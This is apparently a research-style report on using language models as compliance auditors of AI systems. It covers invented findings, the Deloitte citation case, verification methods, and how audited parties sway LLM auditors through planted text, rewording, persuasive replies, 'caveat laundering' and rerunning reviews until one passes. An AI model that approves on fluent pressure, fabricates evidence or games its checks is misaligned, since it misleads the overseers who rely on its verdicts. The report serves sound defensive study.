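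Some of the recorded failures were matters of style. The expected answer to the most frequently failed question was a clear "no", but systems kept answering "not necessarily". Other failures were closer to invented requirements. In one question, a company wanted to use a high-risk system for a new purpose outside the high-risk categories. According to the benchmark's answer, the company would not have to keep logs for that use, but Pharos Labs' assistant answered that the company must keep them for at least six months. Answers failed this point in 39 of 48 gradings.

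The grading can miss invented claims, as the organisers acknowledge. GPT-5.4 checked whether each listed point was present and correct, so an answer that contained every point but also invented a duty would still count as fully correct. A human reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled grading decisions, but that review covered the listed points and tone, not extra claims. Systems that gave longer answers tended to be correct less often, which might mean that long answers contain more inventions, though the organisers did not test this.

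### Studies that count false findings

Nobody appears to have published a count of false findings in LLM reviews against the EU AI Act or the NIST framework. AIReg-Bench compares only scores. The closest evidence comes from reviews of other kinds of documents.

Voboril's loan checker correctly marked 11 of 13 known exceptions to the bank's policy in 11 real applications. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 55% to 98%. In one of the two misses, the model recognised the exception but labelled the rule as compliant because the application already disclosed it. The checker also found exceptions that staff had overlooked.

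Across all 396 checks, the checker reported 41 policy exceptions and 38 cases of non-compliance, or about seven problems per application, with some counted more than once. Voboril says the checker tends to report too much, but did not count the false alarms because that would have taken too much expert time. The study shows that the tool can find real problems, but not how many false alarms a bank employee would have to read.

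In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of error in a more artificial task. Ten models checked 13 engineering requirements from a NASA design challenge against nine quality criteria, such as being unambiguous and complete. Three evaluators on the research team had agreed that about 30 of the 117 resulting judgements should report a problem. In the median of 100 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found 33% of the problems and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound cases. That is about ten problems found, 20 missed and ten false alarms.

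Its median accuracy was 74%, the same as a reviewer would achieve by never reporting a problem. The best of the five Anthropic models found 47% of the problems. Claude Opus 4.7 almost always missed requirements that were unnecessary or did not reflect the original need, which take more judgement to spot than unclear wording. The prompt was deliberately basic, with no examples, so a carefully designed tool might do better.

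Invented evidence seems less common when a model works from a source it can inspect. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), a language model read software and listed the requirements the code fulfilled. A human checker found that seven of the 114 listed requirements (6.1%) were not in the code. The rate was 10.3% for student software and 1.8% for Mattermost, an established messaging program. Seven errors are too few to tell why the rates differ.

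An apparent false alarm may also be a real finding. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested LLM judges on answers that either repeated or avoided a false claim the researchers had introduced. A human check covered 25 cases in which a judge had flagged an answer that avoided the claim. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different, genuine error. In two others the researchers' label was wrong, and one case was unclear. To avoid making a good auditor look careless, a firm that plants ten gaps in a test file therefore needs someone to read each additional finding before counting it as false.

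### Deloitte's review of a welfare system

One well-documented case of invented references comes from Australia. In December 2024, the country's employment department commissioned Deloitte to review whether the IT system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework followed the law and official policy. The system automates penalties for welfare recipients, such as pauses in their payments. Consultants did the review and used language models for parts of it, but the task and the errors were similar to those of an LLM auditor.

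Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, ran to 237 pages, according to the Associated Press (2025). Three days earlier, staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had checked the footnotes of a draft. Emails the department later released show that they listed 12 faults, nine concerning broken web links and three concerning page numbers. None concerned an invented source. The invented books were cited without links, so a check for broken links would have missed them.

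Christopher Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report credited a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book he had never heard of. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the press. According to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025), the report cited two non-existent works attributed to Burton Crawford about a dozen times and a non-existent report attributed to the Swedish professor Björn Regnell twice. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by the legal scholar Terry Carney.

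The report also misquoted a court, which Rudge considered more serious in what was effectively a legal audit. It attributed two sentences to "Justice Davis", a misspelling of Jennifer Davies, in a case about an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. It cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order, but the order has no such paragraphs and does not contain the sentences. The report also cited paragraph 30 for a quotation that is in paragraph 9, and in three places it gave the case number of an unrelated migration case.

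Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance released. Shortly before delivery, staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI tool, to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. They reviewed the results but caught only some of the mistakes. Deloitte had separately used a GPT-based tool, with the employment department's consent, to analyse the system's code.

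Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations because an AI had done the core analysis. Deloitte said the errors did not affect its findings, and the department kept the recommendations unchanged. If Deloitte's account is right, the mistakes entered after the analysis and don't prove its conclusions wrong. But readers could no longer use the footnotes to check those conclusions.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors. In a letter of 8 September 2025, which it has also released, the department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of a contract worth roughly A$440,000. A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had repaid it. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

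The department published a corrected version on 3 October 2025. Within two weeks, *Deloitte AI Scandal* (Karp, 2025) reported new citation errors, and two academics questioned whether their work, now cited in the report, was relevant to it. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* page (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025).

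In one passage of the corrected version, Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025), the reviewers handled missing records well. The law requires an official to make certain decisions about penalties. The reviewers reported that "no records were available to demonstrate compliance", not that officials had failed to make the decisions. They added that their interviewees had not identified any such records either.

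### Exact matching of quotations

The simplest check uses software without AI to search the file or the law for the words of every quotation in a finding. The invented sentences attributed to Justice Davies would have failed this test. The software should ignore differences in line breaks, hyphens and quotation marks, or it will reject genuine quotations copied from a PDF.

A genuine quotation can still mislead. If the hiring tool's file contains the sentence "A recruiter reviews every rejection during the pilot", a finding that human oversight is permanent could cite only the first five words, and the quotation would still match exactly. Displaying the whole sentence beside the finding makes this easier to notice. Matching also can't detect that a passage describes an earlier version of the system, like the old covenants in the loan application. It doesn't help with false claims that something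 is missing either, because they have no words to quote.

### Pointers to article and passage

A stricter format requires each finding to name the framework paragraph and the passage in the file that it relies on. Software can confirm that both exist, and a reader can open them. The software check would have caught the citations to paragraphs 25 and 26, which do not exist, and a reader who opened the cited case would have seen that it concerned migration.

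A source can be real and still not support the claim. Academics suspected this of the citations in Deloitte's corrected report. A citation can also be only partly right. In the first round of the Q&A Challenge, the model with built-in search cited 83.0% of the expected articles and annexes but only 53.6% of the expected paragraph-level references. A citation to superseded law will look correct when checked against an old copy of the Act, so the software needs a current, dated text.

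Requiring a pointer may even encourage a model to invent one. Deloitte's staff had asked their tools to complete citations, and a model told to finish an incomplete reference may make up a plausible one. The format should therefore allow the answer "no passage found", and the software should reject a faulty pointer instead of asking the model to repair it.

A claim that something is missing needs a different kind of evidence, a list of the places the auditor searched. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often gave misleading descriptions of what they had read, which suggests taking this list from the software's log of opened files.

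### A second pass that tries to refute each finding

In a second pass, a model receives one finding together with the documents and the law, and looks for evidence that the finding is wrong. If the finding is that nobody can overrule a ranking, the model searches for someone who can. Unlike quotation matching, this pass can catch false claims that something is missing.

The second model may accept the first model's finding without checking it. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026), which describes a tool for finding security flaws, warns that a model checking a reported flaw may be biased by the report itself. The tool therefore has an agent try to exploit the flaw. Similarly, Jin and Chen propose running both the rejected program and the model's corrected version through tests. A claim about human oversight cannot be tested by running code. The closest equivalent is to give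 the second model the claim without the first model's reasoning and require it to cite a specific passage that contradicts the claim.

A vague challenge works less well. In the second round of the Q&A Challenge, where the user objected to every answer, the model with built-in search rose from 70.9% to 76.7% correct, but GPT-5.5 with web search fell from 89.1% to 84.8%. The longer conversation may explain some of the change. Still, asking a good auditor "Are you sure?" could lead it to replace correct findings with wrong ones.

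The greatest weakness of a second pass is that it usually examines only the problems the first pass reported. In the engineering study by Shefa and colleagues, a perfect second pass of this kind would have removed Claude Opus 4.7's roughly ten false alarms but found none of the 20 problems the model had missed. To find those, the model would also have to check every verdict of "met" for evidence that the requirement was not met, which would take more computing and probably produce more false alarms. If both passes use the same outdated text of the Act, the second will also confirm a deadline that no longer applies.

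## How the audited party can influence the verdict

The checks on findings described so far compare a review with a file the provider wrote. A finding can quote the file exactly, cite the right article and survive an attempt to refute it, but still be wrong about the system because the file is wrong. The provider may also choose the auditor before the review and answer its objections afterwards.

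### What the provider chooses to write

An LLM auditor usually works from the provider's description of a system, without observing the system itself. If the file for a hiring tool says that a recruiter reviews every rejection, the model can check whether the rest of the file agrees. But if the recruiter approves 300 rejections in ten minutes and opens none of them, the model can't detect that from the file. A person who read only the file would miss this too, but a human auditor can ask for the logs or talk to the recruiter.

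A review based only on documents can reward a provider for disclosing less. The provider of SafeRoute, the traffic monitor in AIReg-Bench, could have left out the figures that counted against the system. One developer who tried PASTA considered deleting whatever the tool flagged. A firm can reduce this incentive by scoring a missing item no higher than a disclosed weakness.

A model's verdict can depend on wording as well as content. *Review Arcade* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of scientific papers and found that automated rewriting that made only superficial edits raised the overall score of 36% of papers. A polished technical file might gain in the same way, though probably less on a concrete question such as whether the system keeps logs. A provider could also manipulate a file deliberately. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) found that text planted in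 case materials could often steer models' legal verdicts.

### Systems that change after the review

Even an accurate file describes a system at only one moment. Dussert, who built the GOVLLM tool, uses the term "compliance fiction" for the assumption that a system remains compliant after it passes a review. The vendor may update the underlying model, or users may ask for things that nobody anticipated. If customers begin asking a helpdesk chatbot for medical advice, it could start giving it without any change to its code.

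GOVLLM keeps scoring a chatbot after release. If the score falls below a set threshold, it suspends the model until someone has re-evaluated it. Dussert has not yet validated this process on data from real use.

The argument is a fair criticism of a firm that files its review and never checks the system again, but it is less persuasive against the EU AI Act, which also requires monitoring after release. Dussert relies on one such provision, Article 9(2) on continuous risk management. Article 72 goes further by requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page.

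The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an LLM auditor can check that it exists and covers the right things. The auditor can't tell from the plan whether anyone follows it. A firm could give the auditor fresh monitoring data every quarter, which would partly answer Dussert's objection, but the provider does the monitoring, so it would still be supplying the evidence about itself.

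The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans, three months before the high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, the monitoring duty has applied to AI in some regulated products since 2 August 2026. Providers of these products have to monitor compliance with requirements that do not apply until two years after that date.

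### What happens when the audited party replies

Auditors have good reason to let the audited provider respond to a draft finding, since the provider may know of an annex that the auditor overlooked. Human reviewers also change their scores after such replies. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, authors who answered reviewers with evidence were more likely to gain a higher score than those who offered vague defences, according to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025). It is difficult for an auditor to stay open to good answers without also being swayed by answers that are merely fluent.

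The writer Rohit Krishnan tested how a language model copes with influence from the party it audits in May 2026 and published the results in Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*. One model, the actor, made a decision and assembled the evidence for it. A second model, the auditor, judged whether the decision complied with a written policy. The 150 cases concerned procurement, exceptions to access rules and model card disclosures. Krishnan built every case so that the actor had some acceptable evidence but not enough to meet a condition of the policy, which made any approval a mistake.

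The auditor first gave a private verdict. In most cases the actor then replied, and the auditor decided again. A scorer checked whether the reply contained acceptable new evidence. Krishnan attributed a false approval to persuasion if the auditor initially objected, the actor supplied no such evidence, and the final verdict was "compliant" or "compliant with caveats".

Without a reply from the audited party, the auditor made no false approvals in 25 cases. Replies without new evidence turned about 12% of cases into approvals. Krishnan then reminded the auditor to stay independent and accept legitimate clarification, but not to let confidence, urgency, polish or a cooperative tone replace evidence. This cut the rate to 4%. The rate of false approvals from any cause fell from about 11% to about 5%.

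In one of the model-card cases, the auditor's objection disappeared after the actor replied to it. The actor wanted to certify a model that had passed its overall performance test but did worse on support for small businesses. Under the policy, such a weakness counted against certification unless the actor had disclosed it or had an approved way of reducing it, so the auditor correctly objected. The actor conceded that its record didn't prove its strongest claim, then proposed certifying the model with an explicit disclosure and leaving the weakness to follow-up tests. Krishnan had not scripted or guided this reply.

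Krishnan calls the result "caveat laundering" because the auditor notices an unmet condition but turns it into a careful-sounding caveat and approves the decision anyway. Models can also disregard problems they have noticed without any pressure from an audited party. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had models list the evidence for and against factual claims before judging them. When a model gave a one-sided verdict on a claim with conflicting evidence, its own list usually contained evidence for the other side. This was less common for two open-weight models, at 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 such verdicts.

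With the reminder, all the remaining failures were in model-card cases, especially where the auditor had the raw evidence and the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning. The actor could then aim its reply at the exact question the auditor had left open. This creates a dilemma for a compliance tool, because a provider needs to know why the auditor objected in order to repair the fault.

### How far to trust the experiment

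The group without replies had only 25 cases, so its true rate of false approvals could be as high as 14% even though none occurred. If the rate were 12% with or without a reply, a group of 25 would contain no false approvals about 4% of the time. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that replies affect the rate, but it needs repeating.

The effect of the reminder is less certain. Krishnan gives percentages but not the number of cases behind them. If half of the 125 cases with a reply included the reminder, there were two or three false approvals with it and seven or eight without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

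A more serious limitation is that the auditor should have rejected the reply in every case, so one that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The reminder may therefore have made the auditor stricter without making it better at recognising a good reply. A fuller test would include replies that supply the missing evidence or point out a mistake by the auditor, and would count how often the auditor wrongly kept its objection. Krishnan also doesn't name the models, so a firm can't tell whether the one it uses is affected.

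Some of the approvals counted as failures may have been nearly right. In the small-business example, the policy excused a weakness if the actor had disclosed it, but the actor had only offered to do so. Approval was therefore premature, though "compliant once the disclosure is published" would have been a sensible verdict. The small difference between these verdicts might be one reason why the model-card failures persisted after the reminder.

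### When an auditor may drop an objection

Krishnan proposes a rule for the second verdict. If the auditor objected that the evidence didn't support a required condition, it may approve only after the audited party supplies acceptable evidence for that condition or the auditor explicitly withdraws the condition and explains why.

The rule works well in the clear cases for the hiring tool. Suppose the auditor objects that nobody can overrule a ranking. The objection should stand if the company replies only that it trusts its recruiters' judgement, but the auditor should withdraw it if the company points to an annex that gives the head of recruitment that authority, even if the annex was already in the file. "New evidence" therefore has to include evidence that the auditor had but missed.

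Krishnan considers the rule very stringent and objects that a reply may contain real reasoning without any new facts, such as a better analysis of the same test results. Krishnan also objects that a strict protocol requires its designer to foresee what will count as evidence, which removes much of the advantage of using a language model. The option to withdraw a condition leaves room for good reasoning, but a persuasive provider can use it too. The main benefit of this option is the written explanation, which lets a person see which condition the auditor dropped and judge whether the reason was good enough.

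The way the audited party's reply is presented can also affect the auditor's verdict. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to accept a user's counterargument when it arrived as a follow-up message than when they saw both positions together. Detailed reasoning swayed the models even when its conclusion was wrong, and casual feedback swayed them more than a formal critique. It would make sense to present the auditor's objection and the reply side by side in a new session instead of continuing the conversation in which the auditor raised the objection.

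That would probably reduce the problem without removing it. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had 20 model configurations judge 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, using arguments from both sides. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote the arguments, with sides assigned at random. The stronger advocate won roughly 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge, compared with the 50% expected if the quality of the advocate made no difference. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to over 90% of the time.

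The large proprietary models were among the harder to sway, with the stronger advocate winning about 60% to 63% of the time. Being swayed isn't necessarily an error in cases this difficult, since a better argument may deserve to win. But these judges received arguments from both sides, whereas usually nobody argues the opposite case when a provider disputes a finding about its own file.

### Displays of careful procedure

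A provider can also describe how carefully it worked. If it writes that someone checked every requirement twice, an auditor might check less closely and miss an error. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026), a study of procedural traces, which are accounts of the steps a model claims to have taken.

In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria, such as a low price and good service. One of five language models, acting as overseer, accepted or rejected the recommendation after seeing a set of real customer reviews. Each task had a correct recommendation and a wrong one that failed exactly one criterion, and the reviews always included one that revealed the failure. The assistant's trace ranged from nothing to a step-by-step account in which it claimed to have rechecked the criterion that the wrong recommendation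 failed.

Across 4,551 judgements, the traces made overseers more suspicious. They rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of trace detail. When the reviews didn't say which restaurant they described, overseers also rejected many correct recommendations, 39% when they saw no trace and 60% when they saw the fullest one. Their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones (d′) didn't decline, going from 2.42 to 2.68, but their threshold (c) moved from −0.94 to −1.58, which means they rejected work on weaker evidence. The researchers calculated that a detailed trace would be worth having only if a missed error were about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

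The effect occurred mainly in the three open-weight models. The table shows how often they rejected correct recommendations, with and without labels naming the restaurant in each review.

| Overseer | No labels, no trace | No labels, fullest trace | Labels, no trace | Labels, fullest trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

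The other two overseers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, showed no clear increase. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons for wrongly rejecting a recommendation were that the overseer couldn't match a review to a restaurant. Adding labels eliminated this problem. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the overseer treated a criterion that no review confirmed as one the restaurant had failed. A compliance review can confuse "not shown" with "not done" in the same way. A firm could label each passage of evidence with the system and version it describes.

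Qwen's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so a firm couldn't have filtered out the false alarms by sending only the uncertain verdicts to a person.

A month later, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported an effect in the opposite direction. Fourteen models were each given an image, a question about it and an answer to judge. On average, they rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when no explanation was given, but 29.7% when the answer came with a plain justification. They also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. The justifications made the models more likely to accept answers in general, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Deliberately persuasive arguments worked no better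 than plain justifications, and warning the models to be cautious gave limited protection.

The two studies' results may differ because the claims were easier to check in one than in the other. In the restaurant tasks, the decisive evidence was a short text that the overseer could read. In the image tasks, the models missed more than half of the wrong answers even without an explanation, so when they were given one, they may have relied on it for what they couldn't see. The kind of explanation may also matter. The restaurant traces mostly asserted that checks had taken place, while the image-task justifications gave specific support for the answer. When Cai and colleagues used generic explanations, the models became slightly more likely to reject the answer.

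For a compliance review, this suggests that a boast about thorough checking is less likely to hide a fault than a plausible explanation of something the auditor can't verify. Chen and colleagues caution that their result doesn't cover concealed errors, which a provider's file may well contain.

### Who selects and pays the auditor

Human auditors are also open to influence, even when they can measure the facts themselves. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and send their pollution readings to the regulator. Auditors need technical qualifications, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and can lose their licence for false reports, but the plants choose and pay them.

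Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants, about half of which they randomly placed under four new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Other plants reported paying about 24,000, which was too little to cover the cost of proper measurements at most plants.
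- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without announcing their visits.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

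The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors. Krishnan cites this experiment and argues that an LLM auditor's independence likewise depends on the surrounding system, which determines what the model is shown, who may respond to its findings and when it may revise them.

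Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the four rules together, they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. They also expect the rules to depend on one another. For example, without repeat measurements, auditors might have kept a higher fee and audited no better.

Having an outsider assign the auditor also makes sense when the auditor is a language model, and may be even more necessary because repeating a review until the verdict is lenient costs almost nothing. Suppose a borderline file has an independent 20% chance of passing each time a model reviews it. A provider that runs the review ten times and keeps the best result will pass 89% of the time without changing the file. It can also try several models and prompts. An outsider could prevent this by choosing the model and prompt and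 allowing only one recorded review. When the provider assesses itself, the closest substitute is for someone outside the product team to choose the model and prompt and record every run.

The payment rule applies to the company that sells the auditing tool, since the model receives no money for a favourable verdict. If providers prefer tools that pass their files, a vendor has a commercial reason to make its tool lenient. A central fund would remove that reason only if someone other than the provider also chose the tool.

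Unannounced repeat measurements probably carry over best to AI audits. In Gujarat, engineers measured the pollution again. For a hiring tool, an independent tester would take a random sample of findings, rerun the bias test behind one and inspect the logs behind another. Having a second model reread the same file would not be equivalent, because that model would still rely on the provider's account.

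Paying human auditors for accuracy has no direct counterpart here, since a bonus gives a model no incentive. A firm could instead use the repeat measurements to decide which auditor model to keep or to set the vendor's fee.

The plants under the new rules also polluted less. Nearly all of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which the regulator was most likely to close or cut off from electricity. A more accurate LLM auditor would give a provider much less reason to repair its system if nobody acted on the findings than if someone did.

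## Panels, fixed checks and human sign-off

Unlike the plants in the Gujarat experiment, a firm that assesses its own hiring tool usually has no outsider to choose and pay its auditor. It can still ask several language models instead of one, correct their scores against experts' scores, use ordinary software to check some requirements, and have a person check the result.

### Combining a panel's scores

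A panel needs a rule for combining several scores into one verdict. Suppose three models score the hiring tool's human oversight at 2, 4 and 5, and the pass mark is 4. The tool fails on the average, which is 3.7, but passes by majority vote because two of the three models gave it at least a 4. Averaging lets harsh and lenient scores partly cancel out, but a single very low score can make a tool fail. A majority vote limits the effect of one erratic model, but it also overrules a model that is the only one to detect a real gap.

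Dussert cites work from 2024 in which a panel of smaller models from different families matched human judgements more closely than one large model did, at about a seventh of the cost. That work wasn't about compliance. Dussert also objects that voting and averaging hide disagreement a compliance team would want to know about.

GOVLLM, Dussert's tool for monitoring chatbots, therefore uses a different rule. Each model gives an answer an overall score from 0 to 1, and the software measures how widely the scores spread. If the spread reaches the operator's limit, the case goes to a person. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 have a fairly high average of 0.7, but their standard deviation is 0.22, so a limit of 0.2 would send the case to a person. Dussert argues that models disagree most where the law is unclear, for instance about when a decision counts as automated under the GDPR, and that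 no vote can settle such a question.

Dussert left this rule for future work to test, and it may not work as described. Models also disagree because one is stricter than another, or because one is guessing, as Dussert's least accurate model may have been. The spread of overall scores can also miss disagreement about individual criteria. If privacy and human oversight have equal weight, and one model scores them 1 and 0 while another scores them 0 and 1, both overall scores are 0.5 and the spread is zero.

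GOVLLM has all its models judge the same answer only in test mode. In everyday use, it assigns each criterion to a single model, so there is no second score for comparison. A firm that wanted to escalate live cases when models disagree would have to pay for at least two models on every criterion.

### Mistakes that the models share

A panel helps less when its members make the same mistakes. If each of three models gives the wrong yes-or-no verdict on 15% of requirements, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two models err on the same requirement. The probability of that is 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³, or about 6%.

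Now suppose that all three models misjudge the same 10% of the requirements, perhaps because the file describes planned tests as if they had taken place. Each model still errs on 15% overall, so it errs on 5.6% of the remaining requirements. Even if those errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 11% of all requirements.

| | Independent errors | 10% of items mislead every model |
|---|---|---|
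| One model is wrong | 15% | 15% |
| Majority of three is wrong | 6.1% | 10.8% |
| Majority of five is wrong | 2.7% | 10.1% |
| Three models disagree | 38% | 14% |
| Three models agree and are wrong | 0.3% | 10.0% |

Adding more models of this kind cannot bring the error rate below 10%. Sending disagreements to a person can't either, because even a reviewer who settled every split verdict correctly would leave the errors in the last row. With independent errors, the reviewer would check 38% of the requirements, and almost none would stay wrong. With shared errors, the reviewer would check only 14%, and 10% would stay wrong. The panel with shared errors would seem better, despite being less accurate, because its members disagree less and give the reviewer less work.

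A firm therefore can't tell from agreement between models which kind of panel it has. It needs cases with known answers, so that it can count how often two models get the same case wrong. In this example, two models would both be wrong on about two cases in 100 if their errors were independent, and on about ten if the same items misled both. No study seems to have published such a count for governance reviews, so the close agreement among the best models on AIReg-Bench is hard to interpret.

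Models from different vendors may still make correlated errors, because a misleading passage in the file can mislead every model that reads it. Giving one reviewer the system's logs and another the documentation might reduce shared errors more than adding a third reader of the documentation.

### Calibration against expert scores

A calibration set is a collection of cases that experts have already scored. The firm runs its LLM auditor on them, compares the two sets of scores and works out a correction. If the model gives ten files a 3 and the experts gave them all a 4, replacing each 3 with a 4 removes the error.

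But suppose the experts gave five of those files a 2 and the other five a 4. The model gave all ten the same score, so no rule based on that score alone can separate the two groups. The best single replacement for a 3 is still a 3, which is wrong by one point every time. Calibration can correct a model that scores too strictly, but not one that gives the same score to files that experts rate differently. A firm that finds this second pattern needs a better model, a better prompt or more evidence.

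The set also has to be large enough to estimate the correction. If the model's error varies from file to file with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, 25 cases give the average error to within about 0.3 points, and 100 cases to within about 0.16. If three lawyers spend 20 minutes each on an excerpt, as in AIReg-Bench, each case takes an hour of lawyers' time. Strictness does vary from one question to another, but separate corrections for each article of the Act would multiply the hours needed. The firm should also keep some cases out of the work on the prompt, since a prompt adjusted to fit particular cases will score too well on them.

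A correction is valid only for the model that produced the scores, so the firm must run the set again after every update. Results can change within six months. EQS Group, which sells compliance software, gave four newly released models the same 120 compliance tasks from its first benchmark in October 2025. *EQS AI Benchmark Volume 2* (2026), the company's press release from May, reported major gains in open-ended work. If a better model is no longer too lenient, an old correction that subtracts half a point will make its scores too low.

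When the law changes, someone has to recheck the expert scores that the model is compared with, as well as rerun the model. Experts who scored a file against the AI Act before the amendments of July 2026 may have applied wording that is no longer in force, and rerunning the model won't reveal this.

### Governance-as-Code

Some requirements can be checked without a language model. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) translates parts of the EU AI Act into 43 checks that software can run automatically whenever a developer releases a new version of a system and while the system is in use. Each check passes or fails by a written rule, and the software records the result under the relevant article of the Act.

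| Module | Checks | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | 10, 11, 53 | A summary of the underlying model's training data exists |
| Output monitoring | 5 | 10, 13 | Advice doesn't change with the user's age or income |
| Oversight hooks | 7 | 14 | Irreversible actions wait for a person's approval |
| Robustness testing | 9 | 15 | The system resists enough of a set of attacks |
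| Risk registry | 8 | 9 | New source documents trigger a new assessment |
| Audit logging | 7 | 12 | Nobody can alter the logs unnoticed |

The Act requires "appropriate" robustness but gives no number, so a check needs a threshold from another source. Paul and Nandy have the provider declare the threshold openly and give reasons for it. The threshold is whichever is higher: a minimum taken from a published benchmark or standard, or the level the provider claimed in its own documentation minus a declared tolerance. For example, if a provider claimed that its system resists 95% of attacks, declared a tolerance of three percentage points, and works in a field with a minimum of 90%, the system must resist at least 92%.

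An assessor can dispute each of these numbers more easily than a language model's report that robustness seems adequate. But the formula also favours modest claims, since a provider that had claimed 88% would have to reach only the minimum of 90%. It therefore matters a great deal who sets the minimum, and until harmonised standards exist, the provider largely does.

A declared number can also be ambiguous. One of the two systems in the study, a financial advice chatbot, answered 12,000 questions a day, and staff reviewed 50 of them. A check flagged this as far too few to detect a 5% fall in quality with 95% confidence. If detecting the fall means having a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, 59 answers would be enough. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five points, the team might need about 385. Calling 50 "far too few" fits the second reading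 much better.

The software's clearest success was detecting a change that nobody had assessed. The chatbot drew its answers from a collection of 84,000 documents, which the firm rebuilt every week. Over six weeks, the share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. The model had not changed, so the firm saw no reason for a new assessment and its documentation stayed the same. The software detected the first rebuild by comparing digital fingerprints of the document collection. An LLM auditor that read only the documentation could not have detected it. But a fingerprint also changes when someone corrects a typing error, so a person still has to decide which changes matter.

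Paul and Nandy compared the checks with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. The checks reproduced all eight of the audit's findings on the chatbot and all four on a system that writes marketing texts. For the chatbot, they took 18 hours of work instead of 72. People spent 14 of those hours reviewing the failures that the software had flagged, so the automation saved time on collecting evidence.

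Twelve findings from two systems are a small test. Even if the findings were independent, the true detection rate could be as low as about 74%. The researchers don't report how many flagged failures turned out to be harmless, and the 18 hours don't include writing the checks. Two of the three problems they say trigger penalties concern Articles 9 and 14, which don't apply to such a chatbot until December 2027.

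The checks also leave a good deal to judgement, and Paul and Nandy warn that a pass "certifies only the criteria encoded". Someone has to decide beforehand whether the system is high-risk, and the checks don't cover the provider's quality management, its registration duties or the details of its contracts. The test for bias measures eight features of the text, such as how strongly an answer recommends something, and misses any bias that shows up elsewhere. The check on training data confirms that a machine-readable summary exists, but not that it is accurate.

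### Whether people check the output

Most proposals for automated review end with a person approving the result. Recent surveys suggest that this step is often skipped. Enhesa, a company that tracks regulatory changes, surveyed 273 senior decision-makers at multinationals with at least 5,000 employees. *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (EHS Today, 2026) reports that 40% of compliance teams always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. Among teams that skip checks entirely, 37% reported a regulatory fine, compared with 13% of the others. Hodge (2026) also reported this difference in Compliance Week, in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*.

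The EHS Today headline goes further than these figures support. The figures show how many teams reported a fine, not how large the fines were, and they don't show that skipping checks caused any of them. An understaffed team may skip checks and also miss filing deadlines, and the missed deadlines alone could lead to a fine. The precision of the 37% depends on how many teams skip checks entirely. If there were 30, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 56%.

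Enhesa also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells AI tools that it says amplify human expertise instead of replacing it. The survey asked about guidance on regulations in general, not audits of AI systems. It is still useful evidence that many large firms act on unreviewed output, because respondents had little reason to exaggerate that.

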